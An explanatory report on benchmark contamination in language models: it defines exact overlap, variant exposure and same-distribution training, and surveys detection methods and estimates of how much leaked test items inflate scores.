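# Three senses of benchmark contamination in language models: seen test questions, altered versions of seen questions, and training on earlier problems of the same kind

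## What a benchmark score claims, and three ways training data can weaken the claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and researchers then measure them on tests called benchmarks. Benchmark contamination occurs when the training text contains something close to the test, which can make the score overstate what the model can do. Researchers disagree about how close the text must be to count. Some count only the test questions themselves, others include versions with different wording or numbers, and a few include different questions from the same source.

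A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for combining the results into a score, usually the percentage correct. A test item is a question with its accepted answer or grading rule. Three benchmarks come up often in this field. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems that take several steps to solve. MMLU contains 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, mostly at college level. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students that AI developers also use as a benchmark.

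*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had spent years funding machine translation and vision research that came with grand promises, and it struggled to tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it began to set narrow, concrete problems, releasing data for building a system and scoring every entrant on data that none of them had seen.

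### Training stages and the train-test split

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives text, much of it collected from the web, and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens a little more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or a second model grades the attempts. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

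Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages, so a clean web crawl does not guarantee that a model hasn't seen them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of items from a logic-puzzle benchmark in the reinforcement learning set, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

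The reason for keeping test items out is easy to see in an extreme case. A program that merely stored every training question with its answer would score 100 per cent on those questions and fail on everything else. So researchers hold some data back and score the model only on that. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured quantity, the empirical error, as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

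where $f$ is the model, $D_e$ is the set of test items, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its accepted answer, and $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. One minus this number is the familiar percentage correct. The quantity of real interest is the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$: the average over all the problems that the same source could produce, nearly all of which nobody will ever put to the model.

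The measured error can be treated as an estimate of the expected error when three conditions hold: the test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are independent draws from one distribution; and there are enough of them. The number of items matters more than people tend to assume. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the 30 problems of a year's two AIME papers, and about a third of a point on MMLU.

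A contest's distribution is the range of problems its committee might plausibly set and how often each kind would appear, with favourite topics coming up often and odd ones seldom. This year's problems are a sample from this distribution. If a new committee takes over, or a tester substitutes problems from another country's contest, the distribution changes. This is called distribution shift, and it can lower a score even when no test questions have leaked.

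ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, is the standard example. After researchers had spent years tuning models against the same test photographs, a team built a new test set by repeating the original collection procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs. The team attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets were produced. Tuning seems a less likely cause, because it should have kept the gap the same or widened it over time, and the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

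With language models, the benchmark's makers no longer hand out the training data. Developers collect their own from the web, which also contains the popular tests. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that a better score may mean either that the model has improved at what the test is meant to measure or that it has memorised the test.

### Four claims that people rest on a score

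Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. People use that number to support at least four claims, which need different evidence:

- The item claim: the model answers these particular items correctly.
- The new-problem claim: it would do about as well on new problems of this kind.
- The ability claim: it has the wider ability that the test is named after, here mathematical reasoning.
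- The comparison claim: it is better than some other model with a lower score.

The item claim is little more than a record of how the model did on the test questions. The new-problem claim is an inference from measured error to expected error, and the three conditions above are enough to justify it.

The ability claim needs more evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide that step into two requirements: results must hold up on other benchmarks of the same ability, and the benchmark must capture what people mean by the ability's name. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why adding more items of the same sort cannot establish the claim. A run of correct answers on a law benchmark fits the descriptions "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources"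 equally well. All three imply the same result on every scored item. They imply different results only on a different kind of task, such as writing a memo that requires the model to find current authorities and cite them. The same score may therefore be good evidence about further items from the same template but poor evidence about professional work.

The comparison claim is more modest than the others in one way, because it can be true even when both models' percentages are too high. On ImageNet, the percentages fell but the models' order stayed the same. But the claim also requires that neither model had a head start over the other on the test.

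### One contest problem, three kinds of exposure

Suppose a mathematics contest publishes a new paper each spring. One problem on the 2026 paper is "Nadia has only 5-cent and 9-cent stamps. What is the largest whole number of cents that she cannot make exactly?" The answer is 31, because for any two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ greater than 1 with no common factor, the largest such number is $ab-a-b$, here $45-5-9$. A developer gives the paper to a model, which answers 31.

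Perhaps a teacher had posted the paper with its solutions, and a web crawl had picked up the page before the developer trained the model. The model may then have reproduced "31" without doing any arithmetic. This is *exact overlap*, in which a test item, or nearly its whole text, appears in the training data. Search programs can look for such copies, but it can be hard to decide how much text must match.

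The training data may instead have contained a different version of the test question, which is *variant exposure*. For example, a shop sells eggs in boxes of 7 and boxes of 11, and the reader has to find the largest number of eggs that a customer cannot buy exactly. The answer is 59, but remembering it doesn't help with the stamp question, so the model must have learned some of the method to benefit. The two versions may differ only in Nadia's name, or they may have different stories and numbers.

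In the third case, the model has trained on the contest's papers from 2010 to 2025, which include problems about remainders, areas and paths across a grid, but none like the stamp problem. From these papers, a model can learn techniques, what kinds of problems the committee prefers, and to give whole numbers as answers. This is *same-distribution training*, which means training on other problems from the source or process that produced the test items.

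*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines nearly the same three relations. In its definitions, $D_{con}$ is the suspect part of the training data, $D_{test}$ is the test, and $\mathcal{P}_{test}$ is the distribution behind the test. Contamination is "exact" if $D_{con}\subseteq D_{test}$, "semantic-level" if every test item has a counterpart in $D_{con}$ with the same meaning, and "domain-level" if $D_{con}$ is, at least approximately, a sample from $\mathcal{P}_{test}$. The semantic-level category is stricter than this report's category of altered questions. A paraphrase of the stamp problem falls under it, but the egg problem has a different answer and, read literally, a different meaning.

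Spiesberger and colleagues use a much broader definition. They count a training example as a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. The egg problem could qualify, and so could a textbook exercise that derives the general formula $ab-a-b$, even if its author had never heard of the contest. Variant exposure and same-distribution training can also overlap, because contest committees repeat themselves. If the 2017 contest paper had a coin problem that the same formula solves, training on it would be both.

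At first sight the damage looks like this:

| | Item claim | New-problem claim | Ability claim | Comparison claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact overlap | stands | in doubt | in doubt | in doubt if exposure differed |
| Variant exposure | stands | in doubt for problems unlike those seen | in doubt | in doubt if exposure differed |
| Same-distribution training | stands | stands | in doubt | in doubt if practice differed |

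Variant exposure is the hardest case to judge. A model that solves the stamp problem after training on the egg problem has done more than repeat a memorized answer, and it could probably also solve a version with boxes of 8 and 13. But if the training data contained a similar variant of every question on the exam, the score would be no evidence of how well the model would do on next spring's problems, some of which will need a method it has never seen.

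Equal exposure to contaminated data does not make a comparison between models fully reliable either. Singh and colleagues found that larger models benefited more than smaller ones from the same contaminated data, so contamination can raise the scores of two models with identical training data by different amounts.

The entries for exact overlap may also overstate the damage. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on copies of half of a benchmark's items, scores often rose on the other half too, which memorising the copied items cannot explain. Most of the gain did not carry over to related benchmarks. They call this pattern *shallow generalisation*, and it weakens the ability claim more than the new-problem claim.

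### Earlier problems and the word "contamination"

Many people consider it fair to practise on past exams, as students do when they prepare for AIME by working through old AIMEs. Machine learning has a stronger precedent, because classic benchmarks include a training set intended to come from the same distribution as the test set. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the 1990s, provides labelled digits for training and tests the model on other digits from the same collection. GSM8K likewise includes about 7,500 training problems alongside its test problems. Under the domain-level definition in Chai and colleagues, a developer who trains on those problems as intended has contaminated the model. This awkward result is probably the best reason to define contamination more narrowly.

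Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat leakage and contamination as wrongful and distinguish them from *training on the test task*. This term means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test to choose or shape training data, without using the test items. It covers much more than training on earlier problems of the same kind. For example, it includes adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining text, or trying several mixtures of web pages and keeping whichever gives the best benchmark results. In their view, training on the test task is "not a malpractice" and is in any case unavoidable.

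But they do not think it is harmless, because a model with more practice at the task can look better than a rival for that reason alone. Moritz Hardt, the last of the three, uses the example of an exam in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). He writes that an examiner may well prefer a better student who prepared less to a worse one who crammed, and will then have to correct for the cramming.

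One argument for still calling same-distribution training contamination is that people now want scores to measure more general abilities. MNIST tested whether a model could read digits, so a model that could read new digits from the same collection had succeeded. Few people care about AIME problems for their own sake. They take an AIME score as a sign of mathematical reasoning, and heavy practice on past exams may improve the score more than the reasoning. Chai and colleagues build this concern into their baseline, a hypothetical version of the model whose training data had nothing to do with the test. They count the difference in scores as inflation, wherever the extra practice came from.

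*Contamination* can also be defined by its effect on scores, regardless of which data the developer was allowed to use. *ConStat* (2024), a statistical method for detecting contamination, compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on various reference tests. It classifies cases by where the model's advantage disappears: when the questions are reworded (syntax-specific), on new questions of the same kind (sample-specific), or only on other tests of the same ability (benchmark-specific). By this definition, a model trained on every past exam paper would not be contaminated if it had improved equally on other mathematics tests.

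## Test questions in the training data: definition and detection

Exact overlap comes in degrees, which affect what a model can learn from a copy and how easily a search will find it. Suppose a web page prints the stamp problem from the 2026 contest paper and nothing else. A model trained on that page can learn the wording but not the answer. If the page also gives "31" or a worked solution, the model can learn the answer too. Other pages contain only part of the item. A forum post may quote the second sentence without the first, or mention that the answer to the stamp question was 31 without quoting any of it. Near-verbatim copies contain the whole item with small changes that don't alter the problem, such as a typing error or different notation in a formula.

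Researchers draw the outer boundary in different places. Spiesberger and colleagues allow only differences of formatting in what they call an exact duplicate. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on the subject and leave the choice open in their own definition. Let $D_M$ be the training data of a model $M$, and let $b(x,x')$ be 1 when two texts count as the same, by whatever standard the researcher picks, and 0 otherwise. The model has then seen a test item $x$ if

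$$\exists\, x'\in D_M \;\text{ such that }\; b(x,x')=1.$$

In their terms, a benchmark is fully contaminated if every item has leaked and partially contaminated if at least one has. MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, would be partially contaminated whether 1 or 14,041 of them had leaked, so the share of leaked items is more informative than the label.

Choosing the standard is hard even for people with both texts in front of them. In *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of one training problem and one benchmark problem. The labels included "equivalent" for the same problem in the same or other words, "solution exposure" for a text that gives away the solution without stating the problem, and "changed instance" for the same template with different numbers and a different answer. The reviewers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the pairs, and a third reading settled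 the rest. Xin counts equivalents and solution exposure as contamination but treats changed instances, which would include the egg problem, as legitimate training data.

### How test items get into the data

Most leaks can happen without anyone being dishonest. Benchmark makers publish their questions for others to use, and readers copy examples into papers, forum threads and blog posts, which web crawlers then collect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists two more routes. Developers now use other models to generate a lot of training text, and if they start from a list of benchmark problems, those problems can appear in the output. Developers also download public datasets, some of which include a benchmark's test portion as well as its training portion.

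A question that gets into one popular dataset is likely to spread to others. Xin examined sixteen public collections of maths problems meant for reinforcement learning. Together they have 1,673,514 entries but only 1,197,691 different texts, so more than a quarter of the entries repeat a problem found in another collection.

A test can also influence a model without being in the text it learns from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the public records of open models, found that a training configuration for Nvidia's Nemotron models refers to a version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as validation data, which developers use to check progress during training. Nemotron's developers also report LiveCodeBench-style results for the finished models. A model learns nothing directly from validation questions, but developers who choose settings by the validation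 score are partly tuning the model to the test.

### Searching the training data for copies

The usual way to search for copies is to compare *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, but looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large collection of translated training text, credits the GPT-3 family with making n-gram filtering standard practice.

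A program first standardizes the text, typically by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation. It then stores every 13-word run from each test item in an index. An item of $L$ words has $L-12$ such runs. Next the program slides a 13-word window along each training document, one word at a time, and looks up every run in the index. When it finds a match, the developer removes the document or the matching passage.

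The stamp problem reads: "Nadia has only 5-cent and 9-cent stamps. What is the largest whole number of cents that she cannot make exactly?" It has 20 words and so eight runs of 13. Suppose that a crawl has picked up two pages:

- "PUZZLE CORNER: Nadia has only 5-cent and 9-cent stamps; what is the largest whole number of cents that she cannot make exactly?"
- "Nadia has only 5-cent and 9-cent stamps. What is the biggest whole number of cents that she cannot make exactly?"

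The program flags the puzzle corner because all eight runs match once capitals and punctuation are removed. It misses the other page, although only one word has changed. There are ten matching words before "biggest" and nine after it, and neither stretch is long enough to count as a match. A 50-character rule also misses this page, because the longest shared string has only 46 characters once spaces and punctuation are removed.

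An 8-word window would have caught the altered page, but shorter windows also produce more false alarms. "What is the sum of all positive integers" is eight words long and could begin many contest problems. Even a window of 13 can be too short. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, excludes every file that shared 13 consecutive code tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, 380 of which matched a single benchmark task whose PHP solution used a common way of splitting up a list. Most of the matches seemed to be stock idioms rather than copied solutions, but the developers removed them anyway because they preferred losing good files to keeping a leaked answer. For a similar reason, *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks in Chinese and English, describes its counts from 13-gram matching as upper bounds on real leakage. The rule also needs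 adjusting for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Each Chinese character counts as half a word, so a match requires 26 characters.

A graded score can replace the single hit. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, which presents a small model for robots and cars, compare 5-word runs and give rare wording more weight than common wording. For each pair of training document and test item they compute

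$$s = 0.75\,q + 0.25\,a,$$

where $q$ is the overlap between the questions and $a$ the overlap between the answers. They call an item contaminated if $s\ge 0.8$ or $a\ge 0.5$. A perfect copy of a question without its answer gets 0.75 and falls just short. They settle borderline cases with rules for the particular benchmark and by manual inspection. They then take the contaminated items out of the benchmark and compare the model's scores on the full and the cleaned versions.

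### What developers do in 2026

Many developers still rely on word matching alone. *MiST* (2026), which describes cybersecurity models, uses GPT-3's 13-word rule as its main filter and discards any training sample with even one match. The K2-Horizon team searched all its data for 8-word matches with 208 benchmarks. For GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions, it counted only matches with the test questions, because both benchmarks also include training questions. Contaminated documents made up at most 0.026 per cent of any part of the data, although the team notes that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. The MultiSynt team searched its English web text before translating it into 36 languages, while word matching could still work.

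*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which Nvidia ran on its data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A program reduces each training sample to its problem statement, removes phrases that recur throughout the dataset, and compares the remaining text with every benchmark question. It measures both n-gram overlap and the similarity of the texts' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then checks the closest pairs for direct copies, paraphrases, and leaks of the answer or method. Nvidia removes the samples that the language model rates as severely contaminated.

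To test the judge, Nvidia's developers generated more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks and mixed them with a similar number of harmless problems from the same fields. The judge recognised 87.5 per cent of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1 per cent from the other, and it flagged only one harmless problem. On the real data, the procedure removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the training samples. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0 per cent of those checked. A low rate of contaminated documents, such as K2-Horizon's, can therefore accompany a much higher rate of exposed test questions.

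Xin measured the reliability of several removal rules by checking them against the reviewers' labels. The audit compared the sixteen maths collections with six benchmarks, including GSM8K and three years of AIME. In the table below, cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. Each similarity rule also removes everything the word-overlap rule removes.

| Removal rule | Share of flagged pairs that were real exposure | Share of known exposure found | Problems removed, of 1.67 million |
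|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Heavy word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Text matching plus a language-model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The 7 per cent for exact matching is less bad than it looks, because Xin's "exposure" includes reworded problems, which exact matching is not meant to find. The percentages also cover only pairs that at least one of the searches had turned up as candidates, so they leave out any copy that all the searches missed. They also depend on the data. They come from 146 of the labelled pairs, and on the other 448 the word-overlap rule was right only 18 per cent of the time.

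The loosest rule produces many false matches because contest problems resemble one another. The reviewers checked every match for 59 problems that it would have removed, and 52 of those problems were different from anything in the benchmarks. The rule would still remove less than 1 per cent of the data, which some developers might accept. The judge seems the better choice on these figures, though it too can assess only pairs that an earlier search has found. Standard filters miss nearly all the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

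### Detection without the training data

Outsiders can rarely run any of these searches. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard and found that none of their developers had disclosed the training data. Other methods therefore use the model's output or the probabilities it assigns to text.

Benchmark makers can plan for this problem by adding a *canary string*, a unique string of letters and digits, to their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, included one so that developers could leave out any document that contained it. A model is very unlikely to produce the string by chance, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on text that includes it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have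 all reproduced the BIG-bench string. This shows that documents with the string got into their training data, but it is weaker evidence that the test questions did, because other benchmarks have copied the string into their own files and blog posts about AI evaluation contain it too. A developer who searches for the questions themselves might remove all of them and still keep a blog post that has only the string.

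#### Token probabilities

*Membership inference* is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training makes the training text more probable, so the simplest approach is to measure how probable the model finds the test item. Min-K%, a popular version, looks only at the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. If $E$ is the set of the $k$ per cent least probable tokens in a text $x$, the score is

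$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In the stamp problem, a reader couldn't predict the name "Nadia" or the second stamp's value of 9 cents from the preceding words. A model that gives these tokens a high probability may have seen the problem before. The method assumes that unseen texts contain more low-probability tokens than seen ones, and that a single cut-off separates the two groups.

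That assumption often fails, because plain, formulaic text is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen it, and odd text may stay hard to predict after training. Fu and colleagues describe two earlier studies that tested these methods on the Pile, a public collection of training text. The methods performed close to random guessing when distinguishing texts that models had trained on from texts held back from the same collection. Fu and colleagues then tested three common assumptions and also found results near chance on pretraining data. They suggest that models may learn the general distribution of their training text without memorising individual documents.

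Min-K% had looked better in its original tests, which used Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages dated from before the models' release and the unseen ones from after it, so the method may have detected the difference in dates. This is another example of distribution shift, where a membership test can appear to work because the two groups of texts differ in some other way.

Several studies in the review found that a model can continue a passage word for word if it saw the passage repeatedly in training, especially if the model is large and the prompt is long. Someone who suspects a leak can therefore give a model the first half of a long test question and see whether it writes the second half. If it does, that is good evidence that the model has seen the question, provided that the ending is hard to guess. Because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it, a failed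 attempt is only weak evidence that the question was not in the training data.

#### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues devised a test that looks at the whole benchmark instead of single questions. Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, but a model that has trained on the file may do so, because it has learned which question follows which. The tester computes the probability of the items in the published order and again after each of $m$ random shuffles. If $r$ of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then

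$$p=\frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

is the probability of so high a rank by chance. With 99 shuffles, a published order that beats them all gives $p=0.01$.

Unlike Min-K%, this method needs no cut-off and no collection of texts known to be unseen. It assumes that a clean model would assign every order of the questions the same probability, and Fu and colleagues doubt that this holds for coding and reasoning tests. AIME papers, for example, tend to run from easier problems to harder ones, and a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the paper. The method will also miss many real leaks, because a model can't learn the original order of questions that were scattered over different web pages or that the developer shuffled before training.

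#### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC, which also works on whole datasets. It places another question from the same benchmark in front of the test question. If the benchmark is new to the model, the example reveals something about its format and style, and the model usually becomes more confident about the words of the test question. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example has little to add and may interfere with memorised sequences, so confidence tends to fall. For each item $x$, let $\Delta(x)$ be the average log-probability of its tokens with the example minus the average without it. The score for a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ items is the share for which confidence falls:

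$$S(\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0].$$

If the extra question lowers the model's confidence on 850 items out of 1,000, the score is 85 per cent. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80 per cent as a warning sign. They also advise comparing several models on the same benchmark, because a very varied dataset can reach 60 per cent without any leak.

The researchers tested CoDeC on models with public training data, using some datasets that the models had trained on and others from after the training cut-off. Given a random seen dataset and a random unseen one, CoDeC scored the seen one higher 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for Min-K% and 50 per cent for guessing. The objection about dates applies here too, since all the unseen datasets were newer. A further experiment partly answers it. The researchers fine-tuned four models on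 chosen datasets, and each time the chosen dataset's score rose above 90 per cent. The date can't explain the rise, because the text was the same before and after. But fine-tuning exposes a model to the text much more intensively than a page or two in a web crawl does.

The meaning of a high CoDeC score is less clear. A model fine-tuned on MMLU also got high scores on MMLU questions that it had not seen. The scores of OLMo 7B's training datasets had mostly settled after 10,000 of 477,000 training steps. That is only about 2 per cent of its training, so the model can't yet have been trained on most of the documents in those datasets. CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a source, which could come from exact overlap or from training on data from the same distribution. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the training data.

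### ZebraLogic in the Olmo 3 data

Puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark got into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Spiesberger and colleagues came across complete puzzles, with their solutions, while looking for reworded versions of benchmark questions. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues, for example by working out which neighbour owns which pet. The Olmo team reports a ZebraLogic score for Olmo 3 Instruct.

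For each test puzzle, Spiesberger and colleagues examined the ten most similar training examples. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test set, and of at least 70 per cent of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. The true shares could be higher, since a copy outside the top ten would not have counted. The model's score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning stage, which the researchers think is probably due to the copies. The preceding stage had brought a larger gain, from 18 to 28.4 per cent, with no copies in its data.

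The team filtered its training data and also ran a check involving ZebraLogic on a separate set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, as *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* records. In that kind of check, developers train a model with rewards unrelated to whether its answers are right. If the benchmark score still rises, the model had probably been trained on the material earlier. Neither precaution kept the puzzles out of the Instruct model's data. Word-for-word copies of long puzzles are the easiest case for n-gram matching, so the most likely explanation is that the team left a dataset or a benchmark out of its search, not that the matching rule was weak.

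Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is more contaminated than other models. They could find the copies only because Olmo's developers had published its training data. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT, Claude and Gemini can search those models' training data in the same way.

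## How much seeing the test questions raises a score

Suppose a model saw 20 per cent of a benchmark's items during training. It answers 95 per cent of those correctly and 60 per cent of the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 per cent. If it would also have answered 60 per cent of the seen items correctly without having seen them, seeing them raised its score by 7 points.

More generally, the inflation is

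$$I = s\,(a_1-a_0),$$

where $s$ is the share of items seen, $a_1$ is the model's accuracy on them, and $a_0$ is the accuracy it would have had on the same items if they had not been in the training data. A developer who can search the data can measure $s$ and $a_1$. Measuring $a_0$ would mean training the model again without the items, which is very expensive for a large model. Yet the result depends heavily on it. If the seen items were easy ones, and the model would have got 80 per cent of them right anyway, the inflation is only 3 points. If it would have got 95 per cent right, there is none.

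A model can also get a question wrong after training on it. Olmo 3 trained on copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic puzzles but solved only 32.9 per cent of the benchmark, so it must have failed on at least a third of the copied ones.

### Comparing seen and unseen items

The usual substitute for $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the items it has not seen. Singh and colleagues call the result the *estimated performance gain*:

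$$\text{EPG} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}},$$

where $A_{\text{all}}$ is the score on the whole benchmark and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the items that a search of the training data did not flag. In the example above, this is 67 − 60 = 7 points. The estimate is right if the flagged and unflagged items would have been equally hard for a model that had seen none of them.

Questions flagged as seen often differ from the rest in other ways that affect scores. Websites copy famous puzzles more than obscure ones and also explain them, so a model might solve a famous puzzle even if the developer had removed every exact copy from the training data. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh and colleagues (2026) list difficulty, format, popularity and related training material as ways in which the two groups can differ. These differences can make the estimated effect of seeing a question too high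 or too low. Some of the estimates they collected from developers' own reports are strongly negative, as low as −9.8 points for GPT-3 and −10.6 for FLAN, an early instruction-following model from Google. Seeing a question is unlikely to make a model that much worse at it. It is more likely that the flagged questions were harder, or that too few questions remained for a reliable comparison.

Singh and colleagues applied the estimate to four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models on 13 benchmarks. Each of their four matching rules rates every item from 0 to 1 by how much of it appears in the pretraining text. To set the rating at which an item counts as seen, they chose the cut-off that maximised the EPG divided by its standard error. They divided by the standard error to avoid choosing a cut-off that gave a large EPG based on only a handful of clean items.

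The results varied widely between benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, which has 65 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It was at least 10 points on three others, including MMLU. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of common sense, the rules flagged as many as about half of the items, but the estimates showed no effect on the score. The estimated gains for the smaller, weaker Pythia models were only about 2 to 8 points.

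Within the Llama family, the larger models gained more than the smaller ones on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU. They gained less on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, probably because they had little room left to improve on those tests.

The matching rule also affected the estimated gains. Three of the rules add up all the matching fragments in an item, while the fourth counts only the longest, so stock phrases from unrelated pages cannot add up to a false match. Only the fourth rule detected gains on GSM8K, on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Matching shorter runs of tokens also detected larger gains. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the estimated gain for the largest Llama model never exceeded about 4 points with runs of 10 tokens or more, but it was at least 10 points under the best rule with 8-token runs.

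Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination. They may be right, but their method could overestimate it. They choose the rule and cut-off that give the clearest gap, which favours any that happen to separate easy items from hard ones. They acknowledge this risk and describe their evidence as correlational.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a harsher measure, which marks as wrong every test item that a model recites. The researchers gave four open base models, which had been through pretraining only, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some recited other items from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1 per cent of GSM8K's test items and 96.3 per cent of HumanEval's. When the recited items were marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell by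 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points.

This calculation sets $a_0$ to zero, so the loss is the most that the recited items could have added. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent. The items it did not recite make up 19.9 per cent of the test, so it must have answered about 86 per cent of them correctly. Using that accuracy as the estimate for the whole test gives an inflation of about 5 points instead of 74. That may be too low, since ERNIE could have seen many items without reciting them.

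ERNIE's original average was 5.3 points above that of Tencent's model, so ERNIE would lose its lead if about a third of the 16.6 points came from recall.

### Planting test items in the training data

Researchers can avoid guessing at $a_0$ by planting test items themselves. The *LeakScale* experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks, each asking the model to pick one of four values with nothing to reveal which was right. One copy of each model trained on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so every task could be tested on a copy that had seen its answer and one that had not. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Even though the training data repeated each record 32 times, accuracy reached only 28 to 36 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. Because skill can't help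 with these tasks, the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, took questions from seven real benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, because a copy of one question could have given away the answer to another. They then divided the remaining questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others at random positions, between 4 and 144 times.

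The table shows the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is the Chinchilla ratio, named after a DeepMind model, and it gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing.

| Model size (parameters) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
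| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by almost 16 points, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3. The larger models in the table were also trained on more text, so the table understates the effect of size. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

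Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, also found larger effects in larger models. They planted translation tests in the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then scored the models' translations in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. When the text contained both each sentence and its reference translation, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Gains on the following year's tests, which the researchers had not planted, were as much as 26 points lower, so better translation explains little of the increase.

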